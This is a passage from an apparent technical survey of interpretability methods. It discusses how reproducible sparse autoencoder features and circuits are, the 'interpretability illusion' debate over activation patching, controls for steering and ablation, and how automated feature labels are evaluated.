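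$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i, d_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

Unstable features are active less often than stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial properties of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% of the labels of stable features. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy using only their labels.

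The proportions depend heavily on the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

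The ReLU SAEs are the most stable but explain the least variance. The lower explained variance doesn't fully explain their stability, because the ReLU SAE with 91 active features explains almost as much variance as the TopK SAE with 32 and is still more stable. A researcher can get a high stability score by choosing the older ReLU design, so the score means little without the type of SAE and the reconstruction error.

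Gerasimov and colleagues also asked whether runs that learn different features might still agree on the plane containing them, since different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. They created synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 true features. Eighty of these pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the runs broadly agreed on where the plane was.

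GPT-2 showed a similar pattern. The subspace spanned by the unstable features in one run closely approximated the one in other runs. However, its effective dimension is about 60% of the full space's, compared with 80% for the stable features, and two subspaces that large would overlap a good deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that other mechanisms may produce some of the unstable features.

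If only the subspace recurs across seeds, a researcher can claim that the model represents something in it, but not that the model uses one particular direction as a variable. A claim about a subspace may be enough for steering, as Joshi and colleagues argued, but the label of a single feature would not refer to anything definite in the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

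### More data

Some of the disagreement between runs might be due to too little training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and compared the smaller runs with the largest. In one type of SAE for Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a close one-to-one match after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstructions were nearly as good with far less data, so an SAE can score well on this usual measure long before its features stabilize.

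More data doesn't remove all the instability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%. The kind of text also affects stability. When Cho and colleagues trained SAEs for Pythia-2.8B on text that the model itself had written, 29% of features recurred across seeds, compared with 13% for a dataset of instructions and answers. In other models, the model's own text did no better than ordinary web text, although they had expected it to do better because it contains nothing unfamiliar to the model.

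### What recovery theorems promise

Some mathematical results give conditions under which a dictionary must contain a network's true features. These results assume that true features exist and that each activation is a weighted sum of a few feature directions, so they do not show that a language model has such features.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, reach a mostly negative result. They study a simplified SAE with no bias terms and the same weights in its encoder and decoder. It recovers the true features if these are extremely sparse, so that an input almost never has more than one of them. Otherwise it generally fails. In one of their examples, three features have the strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two have opposite directions. The activation is

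$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1.0 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The SAE gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The feature that was strongest now looks weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. No method could distinguish the original strengths from these using this activation alone, because both sets produce exactly the same activation. The example therefore shows a loss of information in the network as much as a failure of the SAE.

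Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic because they rule out such cases. They assume that an input never has more than $K$ true features, that different combinations of features always produce clearly different activations, and that the inputs are varied enough to include every combination of $K$ features. Under these assumptions, no dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ features per input. A dictionary with even one feature fewer in total than the true one would need at least $2K$ features on some input, or at least 40 if $K$ is 20.

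Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every true feature, and their reconstructions are only approximate. Peng and colleagues prove that even then, as a dictionary grows, it should contain more and more of the true features, starting with the most common. Someone who nearly always sees trees next to pavements could save space with a single word for "tree by a pavement", but a tree in a field would then be awkward to describe, so separate words are more efficient. The result requires that two features that usually occur together each sometimes occur without the other, and the researcher has to set the number of active features to roughly the right value. It also applies only to dictionaries whose error is close to the lowest possible, and training may not find one.

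Peng and colleagues tested the theory's predictions on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older technique, the overlap was usually zero and never more than 15%. In some cases, a general feature split as the dictionary grew and then came back in an even larger one. This qualifies the coloured-shapes example, because splitting may be a problem of medium-sized dictionaries.

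The results make it more plausible that some features don't depend on the details of the SAE, but they don't show that the models use those features. An embedding is a model's final output, so no later layer uses it. A pattern in the texts could also produce the same features in every SAE. In the SAEs with about 4,000 features, 30% of features didn't persist, and a researcher with only one dictionary can't tell which ones.

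### Many circuits for one small network

The same question arises for circuits, and the clearest evidence comes from *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025). Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit instead of relying on a search method that might miss some.

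Many different circuits reproduced the network's output perfectly. A given circuit's neurons could also be interpreted as logic gates in several consistent ways. XOR itself can be broken down into checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1, or into checking for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1.

A circuit that gives the right output isn't necessarily complete, so the tests that Wang and colleagues applied to IOI might have eliminated some of the rivals. Méloux and colleagues therefore also worked in the other direction, starting with a proposed algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping values between inputs, as Mueller and colleagues did for the carried 1 in addition. This test is stricter because it checks the steps as well as the answer. Even so, more than one algorithm passed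 perfectly, and one algorithm could match several parts of the network.

A network with only four possible inputs gives researchers little evidence for choosing between explanations. A language model has vastly more inputs, which should rule out more explanations, but it also has vastly more components to build them from. The experiment therefore can't show how many rival explanations the IOI circuit has, but it does show that perfect scores on the usual tests don't guarantee a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting that explanations may not be unique, and asking only that they predict or control behaviour, or requiring them to pass several complementary tests.

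### How much circuit discovery varies

Even where a single best circuit exists, researchers may not find the same one twice. Most methods estimate how much each connection matters on each input, average the estimates over a sample of inputs, and keep the connections with the highest averages. Suppose two connections have true average scores of 0.051 and 0.049, and the cut-off is 0.050. A slightly different sample could easily reverse their order, so a tiny change in the estimates would produce a different circuit.

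*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that estimates of each connection's effect vary considerably from one input to the next. Much of the paper concerns methods that approximate these effects from gradients, but the variation remained in GPT-2 small on the IOI and greater-than tasks when the effects were exact. The variation therefore comes partly from the model, which doesn't use the same connections equally for every sentence. Averaging over more inputs would make the ranking of connections steadier but hide these differences.

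The stability measures in this work, such as the overlap that Rai and colleagues reported, weight all edges equally. A circuit might have a stable core of edges that produces most of its effect, along with minor edges that vary. In GPT-2, the stable features similarly have most of the effect. Overlap measures that gave more weight to important edges would show whether the same is true of circuits.

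### Reruns, other methods and other networks

If a researcher looks for the same feature or circuit again and changes only the seed or the sample of inputs, the network stays the same, so any disagreement comes from the method. The 30% to 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found is evidence of this kind, and so is the instability of circuits across samples.

Agreement between reruns is less informative, because the same method can produce the same error every time. In the absorption example, the faulty dictionary has a lower penalty than the correct one, so most seeds might produce a "starts with L" feature that does not activate on "lion". That feature would count as stable. Comparing seeds can therefore detect accidents of training but not a systematic bias in the SAE.

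Using a different method on the same network can reveal such a bias if the two methods don't share it. Comparing SAEs of different sizes or designs is only a partial test, because they all describe activations as sparse sums of directions. Circuit results may also disagree only because they use different ablations, as Miller and colleagues showed for compiled networks.

Retraining the network itself may produce one that works differently, so the original may still use a feature that the new network lacks. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms of some circuits stay fairly constant over training and across model sizes, even when other components take over the individual steps. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) found that a linear map plus a constant shift could carry an SAE's weights from one language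 model to another of a different size. The paper concludes that small and large models represent information in very similar ways. This suggests that dictionaries capture something general, but it doesn't show whether a particular direction is a variable in either model.

### What would settle it

The most convincing result would be agreement between methods with different assumptions on features chosen in advance. Researchers could take 100 features from one SAE, including some chosen at random, and write down what each one represents and how removing it should affect a particular task. Other researchers would look for the same variables with methods that don't rely on sparsity, such as difference-in-means and distributed alignment search. The researchers would compare the directions and check whether editing each one had the predicted effect.

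Researchers should fix the list beforehand because a dictionary with thousands of features will nearly always contain something similar to what another method finds. The comparison also needs a baseline, such as the agreement for random directions with the same average strength. If the methods agreed on a direction and on its effects, it would be hard to argue that the feature was a product of the SAE. If they agreed only on a subspace, researchers should limit their claim to the subspace. If they disagreed completely, the label might still describe the texts that activate the feature, but there would be little reason to attribute the feature to the model.

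The same design would work for circuits if researchers fixed the list of components and their roles before applying a second method or a new sample of prompts. Makelov and colleagues came close to using this design for features when they compared SAEs with a supervised dictionary for IOI. But both tests require a property that people can already name and recognise. Neither could determine whether a feature belongs to the model or to the dictionary if no one would have thought to look for it without the SAE.

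## What changing a feature shows about the model

A feature could appear in every dictionary even if the model computes it but never uses it. To rule this out, researchers change the feature and see whether the output changes, as they do with attention heads. But patching a head replaces its entire output, while patching a feature moves an activation only along one direction, which can introduce errors that patching a whole head can't.

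### A patch that opens a new route

To patch a single direction, a researcher takes a vector $v$ of length 1, runs the model on two inputs, and copies across only the part of the activation that lies along $v$. If $h$ is the activation being changed and $s$ is the one on the other input,

$$h' = h + (v \cdot s - v \cdot h)\,v.$$

Suppose $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular unit vectors in a component's activation space. The activation is $u$ when the correct name comes first in the sentence and $-u$ when it comes second. Later layers read $w$ but not $u$, and the activation never contains any $w$ on real text, so the component doesn't affect which name the model outputs.

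Patching the whole component replaces $u$ with $-u$, and the output stays the same. Patching along $u$ does the same thing, and patching along $w$ replaces zero with zero. But suppose the researcher patches along $v = (u+w)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $v \cdot h = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $v \cdot s = -1/\sqrt{2}$, so

$$h' = u - \frac{2}{\sqrt{2}} \cdot \frac{u+w}{\sqrt{2}} = u - (u + w) = -w.$$

The patch has erased $u$ and created $-w$, which later layers read. If $-w$ happens to favour the other name, the output changes as the researcher predicted, but through a route the model had not been using.

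Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and report a case of it in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes the order of the names in IOI sentences. They searched the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found contributes little to the task, and the residual stream just after that layer, which carries the S-Inhibition Heads' signal to the Name Movers.

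They then split each direction into a part that later components can read and a part that they can't. The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions inside the MLP have no effect on anything later. Every part of the residual stream is read by some later component, so there they counted only what the three main Name Movers read. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference on average. A reduction of 100% means the model favours neither name, and a larger reduction means it favours the wrong one.

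| What the patch replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The unreadable part of that direction | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, patching the direction, its readable part or the whole activation has similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears when the patch leaves out the part of the direction that nothing reads, and patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the model's preference for the correct name. Overfitting doesn't explain this, because the test sentences used new names and templates. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. An MLP with random weights has learned nothing about names, so a successful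 patch there can't show what the MLP does.

They expect the illusion to be common. Whenever one component passes information to another through the residual stream, the MLPs between them also receive it, so their activations will usually vary with the concept. Their output matrices can also write in almost any direction, including the one that later components read. An MLP can therefore contain both ingredients of the illusion even if it plays no role in the task.

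They also studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL. By patching one direction in an MLP, they could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the unreadable part of the direction or patched the whole MLP. They found something similar with ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, ROME's edits were nearly equivalent to interventions on a single direction. With the unreadable part of that direction removed, these interventions scored below 0.001 on a scale where 1 is complete success. This may explain why Peter Hase and colleagues found that ROME can edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

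### Are these effects illusions?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, think these results are discoveries about how a network distributes information. Part of their case concerns a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into three numbers and then into an output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

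The output always equals the input. It does not depend on $h_1$, $h_2$ is dormant, and $h_3$ carries the signal. If a researcher patches $h_3$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$, the output is 5. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ between the same runs gives $h = (3, 2, 1)$, and the output is also 5, even though this patch leaves $h_3$ unchanged.

Wu and colleagues applied the splitting test to $h_3$, the direction that everyone considers faithful. Its readable part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8, so only 20% of the effect remains and the test wrongly rejects $h_3$. However, the patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. After rescaling, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that the original code rescales, and they expect this to increase the loss, but rescaling reduces it.

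The rescaled test doesn't work in the toy network either, because it also passes the illusory direction. The network's output is a single number, so only one direction can affect it, and the readable part of every direction lies along that one. The MLP in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, which makes it possible for the test to distinguish between directions.

The reply is still right on the more general point that natural activations can vary along directions that do not affect later layers, so a direction the model uses may have a component that those layers do not read. Makelov and colleagues also concede that in the toy network one can rotate the axes so that the illusory direction plays the role of $h_3$. In a real transformer, the same rotation would mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, so their argument assumes that MLPs and heads are meaningful units.

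Another possibility is that the MLP contains two real signals about the order of the names that normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two communicating components. Cancellation does happen between whole heads, though, as with the Negative Name Movers.

Wu and colleagues also consider the IOI evidence weak. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. A large percentage reduction in the logit difference can reflect a very small change in the output. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name has all the remaining probability, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components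 usually share a signal, so a patch to one component that removes nearly half the logit difference would matter. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce one particular answer.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got almost the same results, with patching changing about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both their reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a dormant route should be called an "illusion". That matters less for claims about features, because even if the route is a real part of the network's structure, the unmodified model doesn't use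 it on these inputs. A patch that opens the route is therefore not evidence that the model uses the direction.

SAE features are probably less prone to this problem than directions found by searching for an effect. In the example with $u$ and $w$, real activations never contain $w$, so an SAE that mixed $w$ into a feature's direction would reconstruct them less accurately. Whole-head patches avoid the problem because they insert an activation that the head produced. But they can still combine that activation with outputs from other heads that would never accompany it on real text. Lin and Liu warn that this could activate a dormant pathway later in the network.

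### Keeping the reconstruction error

Adding only the change in a feature to the original activation, as in the earlier ablation example, keeps the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If $h = b + Dz + e$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, $z$ holds the feature activations and $e$ is the error, then changing $z$ to $z'$ gives

$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z' - z).$$

Inserting $b + Dz'$ instead would also delete the reconstruction error $e$. Suppose a model scores 3.0 on a task, 2.4 when the unedited reconstruction replaces the activation, and 2.2 when the edited reconstruction does. The missing error accounts for 0.6 of the 0.8 drop, and the feature for about 0.2 if the two effects simply add up. Lamsiyah and colleagues list this null edit, in which the features keep their original values, among the controls for an intervention. With the error-preserving formula, a null edit must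 change nothing, so it is a useful check on the code.

Changing a feature can produce an unnatural activation even when the researcher keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction error. If a prompt mentions Dallas and the researcher deletes the feature for Texas, the other features and the error still reflect a sentence about a city in Texas. The model may never have encountered that combination, so the unusual combination, rather than the missing Texas feature, could be causing its response. Replacing the feature's value with one it takes on another real input reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the rest of the activation still comes from the original input.

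### Do the scores that find features predict their effects?

Researchers usually find a feature by checking when it is active, then assume that changing it will affect the associated behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested this assumption with SAEs for one layer each of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their eleven tasks included IOI, arithmetic, antonyms and country capitals. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and measured the effects of changing them on another 1,755, keeping the SAE's reconstruction error in every edit.

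A simple case shows why the assumption can fail. Suppose an activation always has the form $(x, x)$ and the output depends only on the second number. A feature that tracks the first number predicts the output perfectly, but steering along it doesn't change the output. If the output depended on the first number instead, steering would change it, but all the natural activations and outputs would stay the same. Any score based only on these would therefore be the same for both networks. Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which covers correlations, differences between class averages, and probes.

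Someone with access to the model's weights can use gradients to distinguish them. If $F(h)$ is the model's log probability for the right answer and $\Delta(h)$ is the edit, the average effect of a small edit is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h) \cdot \nabla F(h)\big].$$

Marks and colleagues used the same kind of gradient estimate to choose nodes for their circuits. Guo and colleagues compared it with a linear probe's prediction. The probe fits a line relating the feature's activation to the output across prompts, then multiplies the slope by the size of the edit. For small steering edits, the gradient estimate was almost exactly right, while the probe typically overestimated the effect by a factor of more than a hundred.

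The gradient correctly predicted whether ablating a single feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe could score below chance because the scoring counts a prediction of no change as wrong. It often predicts no change because it reads only the last token, where many of the features never fire. Its low scores therefore partly show that it was reading the wrong position, and not only that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effects.

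In one example, the prompt for Gemma-2-9B was "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that ranked first by an importance score had almost no effect on the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403, although the edit was a quarter as large. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

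A better test is whether features chosen by their gradients have larger effects on new prompts. Ablating sets of up to ten such features had a larger effect than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients, in every combination of model and task. The gradient-chosen sets also had larger effects on average than sets chosen by the importance score in three of the four models. Gradients are therefore a good way to find features worth testing. A large effect doesn't establish a mechanism, though, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether any of these features is necessary, sufficient or the only cause of a behaviour.

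### The size of the dose

The gradient predicts the effect of a small change, and the prediction becomes less accurate as the change grows. When Guo and colleagues steered by as much as the feature's highest observed activation, the gradient still predicted the direction of the effect correctly for nearly all features. At five times that amount, the effect per unit of steering differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. The experiment that made Claude 3 Sonnet identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge used ten times the feature's maximum. That experiment used a different model and SAE, so the prediction may fail at a different point, but an effect at that strength is weak evidence of what the feature does at ordinary strengths.

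Clamping a feature to a large value also magnifies small errors in its direction. Suppose an SAE's learned direction includes a stray component of 0.05 along a dormant direction $w$. At a natural strength of 3, the feature adds 0.15 along $w$, perhaps too little to matter. Clamping the feature to 30 raises this to 1.5. The output might then change because of $w$, even though the rest of the direction is correct.

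Researchers need to report how much they changed a feature in a form that others can compare. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that doubling the length of a feature's direction and halving its activation leaves the reconstruction the same. Adding 1 to the feature then changes the model's activations by twice as much, so "a strength of 5" could be a small change with one dictionary and a large one with another. It is clearer to report the length of the change in the model's activations, along with the feature's normal range. Adding a random direction of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from the size of the change.

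It is hard to say when an activation has become unnatural. Guo and colleagues report that almost all of a typical steering edit lies outside the space spanned by the activations they observed. But each group in this comparison had at most eleven prompts, whose activations can span only ten of the hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Nearly any direction would fall outside such a small space, so the result doesn't show that moderate steering is unnatural.

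Changing a feature can also have effects that nobody measured. Strengthening a feature for errors in code might change how the model writes ordinary prose, and an experiment limited to code wouldn't reveal this. The best evidence for a feature's role would be an effect that appears when the feature is set to values it normally takes, grows steadily as the feature is strengthened, and doesn't extend to unrelated tasks. If the effect appears only at extreme values, the researcher has shown that the feature can control the output but not that the model normally uses it.

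### When removing a feature changes nothing

Ablation has the opposite weakness, since it can make a feature that the model uses look unimportant. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the logit difference, and a later component adds 1.5 when the feature is missing. Removing the feature then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. This accurately measures the effect of removing the feature, but it understates the feature's normal contribution of 2.

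Researchers call this compensation self-repair, and they found it in attention heads before they found it in features. The Backup Name Movers in the IOI circuit are one example. Rushing and Nanda (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that later components partly compensate for ablated heads and that the amount varies between inputs. A small average effect could therefore hide a large effect on inputs where little compensation occurs. Researchers can measure the direct contribution of a head or feature by removing it while holding later components at their original values. Comparing the result with that of an ordinary ablation shows how much self-repair took place.

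A similar problem arises when several parts carry a signal jointly. Wu and colleagues tried to change the order of the names by patching one direction in a single head in layer 8, but the answer never changed for any head. Patching the two most important heads together changed it less than 20% of the time, while patching the output of the whole attention layer changed it about 48% of the time. Anyone who tested these heads separately and looked only at whether the answer changed would have concluded that none of them mattered.

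Like feature splitting, the error term can make an ablation incomplete, because it can retain part of what the researcher meant to remove. In the two-dimensional example used to introduce SAEs, ablating a feature left −0.1 in the second coordinate. Keeping the error term prevents a different mistake but allows this one, though the leftover should be small if the SAE reconstructs that part of the activation well.

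### A feature that predicted failure

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, show that an ablation with no effect is hard to interpret. They gave GPT-2 small 300 IOI prompts, of which it got 79.7% right, and looked for SAE features in layer 8 that were more active when it failed. Of the 24,576 features, the one that best separated failures from successes had an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its automatically generated label refers to cryptographic keys.

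The feature was responding to "the keys", one of the eight objects that people in the sentences hand over. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with keys, but on only 19 of the other 255. Removing the feature lowered accuracy on the prompts with keys from 6.7% to 4.4%, a difference of one prompt. Accuracy should have risen if the word was activating a concept from computer security that disrupted the model's choice of name.

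Moghadasi and Ghaderi consider three explanations. The feature may be a by-product of reading "keys" and play no part in the failure, several features may cause the failure together, or the damage may occur before layer 8. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Other features were almost as strongly associated with failure, so removing them as a group would have been a natural next step.

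Moghadasi and Ghaderi may also have defined failure too broadly. They counted a prompt as a success only if the first word the model produced was the correct name. After "gave the keys to", the model might well continue with "the", which would count as a failure although it hadn't confused the two people. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, far above the 79.7% success rate here. If the failures were mostly of this kind, the feature would have no connection with the choice between names, and the ablation would have tested an explanation of the wrong behaviour.

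Two further checks weakened the case for the feature. When they regenerated the prompts with different random seeds, the model still failed on 75% to 93% of the prompts containing "keys", but this feature ranked first in only one of five runs. A classifier that used the model's ordinary activations also predicted failure as well as one that used the top 100 SAE features, with AUCs of 0.929 and 0.927. The effect of the word "keys" held up, at least with this scoring, but the evidence doesn't support attributing the failures to this particular feature.

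### Controls for heads and features

Most of the controls that feature interventions need would also improve experiments on attention heads. Whether they change a feature or a head, researchers should compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size, test unrelated tasks, and measure the effect with and without compensation by later components. They should also predict which intermediate quantities will change, because many mechanisms could produce the same final answer.

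Some controls apply mainly to features:

| Extra control for a feature | What it detects |
|---|---|
| A null edit, with the reconstruction error kept | Damage caused by the SAE and not by the edit |
| Several doses, including values the feature takes on real text | Effects that appear only at unnatural strengths |
| A patch of the whole activation at the same place | A dormant route opened by moving along one direction |
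| Removal of related features together | A concept that the dictionary has split into pieces |

If patching the whole activation has no effect but patching the feature does, the feature patch may have activated a dormant route, or the whole-activation patch may have changed two real signals that cancel. If both patches have an effect, the feature still may not carry the information, because the whole activation contains much else. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, where every signal from earlier layers has to pass through the patched activation, and then checking which components write to the feature's direction and which read from it.

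Zero ablation can set an attention head to an unnatural value, which is one objection to the method. But a researcher who patches a whole head with its activation from another input at least knows that the head can produce that activation. For a feature, the researcher has to show that the edited activation is realistic before the same change in output can support the same conclusion.

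## Whether labels and large dictionaries need tests of their own

Researchers use an intervention to test one feature at a time, and they have to decide which feature to change and what effect to expect. Both decisions usually depend on the feature's label. Large dictionaries have too many features to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels. Researchers then find features to study by searching the labels or ranking all the features in the dictionary. This process can introduce errors that the circuit tests were not designed to catch.

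### How a label gets its score

To label a feature, researchers usually collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. A second model then uses the label to predict which texts in a new set will activate the feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, GPT-4o-mini wrote each label from up to 15 texts. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each of 100 texts activated the feature, as half of them did, and the label's score was the share of correct judgements. In a variant called fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.

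The second step avoids the circularity of testing a label on the texts that suggested it. New activating texts help, but the choice of non-activating texts matters as much. Suppose a feature fires only on the word "lemon" but is labeled "fruit". All 50 activating texts mention a fruit, and perhaps one of 50 random texts does, so the judge classifies 99 of the 100 correctly. If the non-activating texts were all about apples and pears, the judge would get only 50 right, no better than guessing.

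Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis to test on such hard negatives. They add that the test has to fit the label's meaning. A feature for plural nouns should still fire when one plural noun replaces another, but a feature for a particular word need not.

### Texts the feature misses

If a feature for harmful requests fires on only some of them, its activating texts will look just as convincing as if it fired on all of them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for the missing cases by having GPT-4.1-mini read 15 of a feature's activating texts and write ten similar ones. They defined a feature's sensitivity as the share of the new texts that activate it.

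They didn't show the model a label, because a bad label would produce unsuitable texts and make the feature look insensitive. When they added automatic labels in early experiments, the new texts were less likely to activate the feature. They suspect some of the labels were too general.

In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features, 82 of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, and 23 had 0.2 or lower. An alarm based on one of those 23 features would miss at least four out of five texts of the kind it seems to detect. But each sensitivity score is a rough estimate based on only ten texts. A feature that fires on 70% of similar texts would score 0.5 or lower about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may be more sensitive than measured.

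To check whether the generated texts were poor imitations, human judges compared them with real activating texts without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from real ones, and gave 83% of the real texts the same rating. Poor imitation therefore explains few of the failures.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, and larger dictionaries also did worse in seven other sets of SAEs. Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. These averages cover only features that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired on shortened versions of their texts. These two conditions excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries, so the study provides little evidence about rare features or those that depend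 on a long context.

### One label for 101 features

A label can also describe a feature accurately without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 features that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand, using only 235 different labels. 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and the label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features across two models. The annotators' notes show that they knew of differences this label left out. For example, one feature fired in algebra and another in scientific writing.

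McCann measures the loss in bits. Identifying one feature among $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, and if $n_a$ features share label $a$, the label supplies

$$\log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

of them on average. With four features, two of which share a label, the labels supply 1.5 of the 2 bits needed. For the 722 features they supply 6.65 of 9.50 bits, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven features.

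The usual scores don't show whether a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones, because they test each label against one feature at a time. McCann proposes also comparing each feature with its closest neighbours. A judge would see one text that activates only the feature and another that activates only the neighbour, then say which fits the label better. "Plural nouns" would score about 50% if both features respond to plural nouns. Another proposal, which needs less computation, is to divide a label's score by the number of features that share it, but this would penalise a correct label just because it is also correct for other features.

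The 82.1% figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary dictionaries. The labels come from a project largely about subject–verb agreement, so many of the features concern plural nouns. The features also come from many layers, and a model may carry the same information through several of them. McCann expects machine-written labels to collide more often but didn't measure this. They might collide less, since a language model can easily write more than the annotators' average of three words.

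Attention heads can share a name too, as do the eight called Backup Name Mover. This does little harm because the name describes a role and the circuit specifies which heads have it. The name "Name Mover" is more trustworthy than most feature labels because it is based on both the head's attention and its weights.

Feature labels could also have a second source of evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish labels for what activates a feature from labels for what the feature contributes to the output. If a researcher writes a label from activating texts and then checks it against the feature's effects, the check is independent of those texts, and the label can easily fail it. McCann cites 2023 work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who found that high label scores for neurons do not necessarily predict what happens when someone intervenes on those neurons.

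### Labels that work on an untrained network

Even an accurate, specific label may describe something the model never learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

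In the largest model, the trained and random versions had similar label scores. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier results from a one-layer model. Reconstruction measures were also often similar between trained and random versions. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token appeared, and the label scores fell almost to chance.

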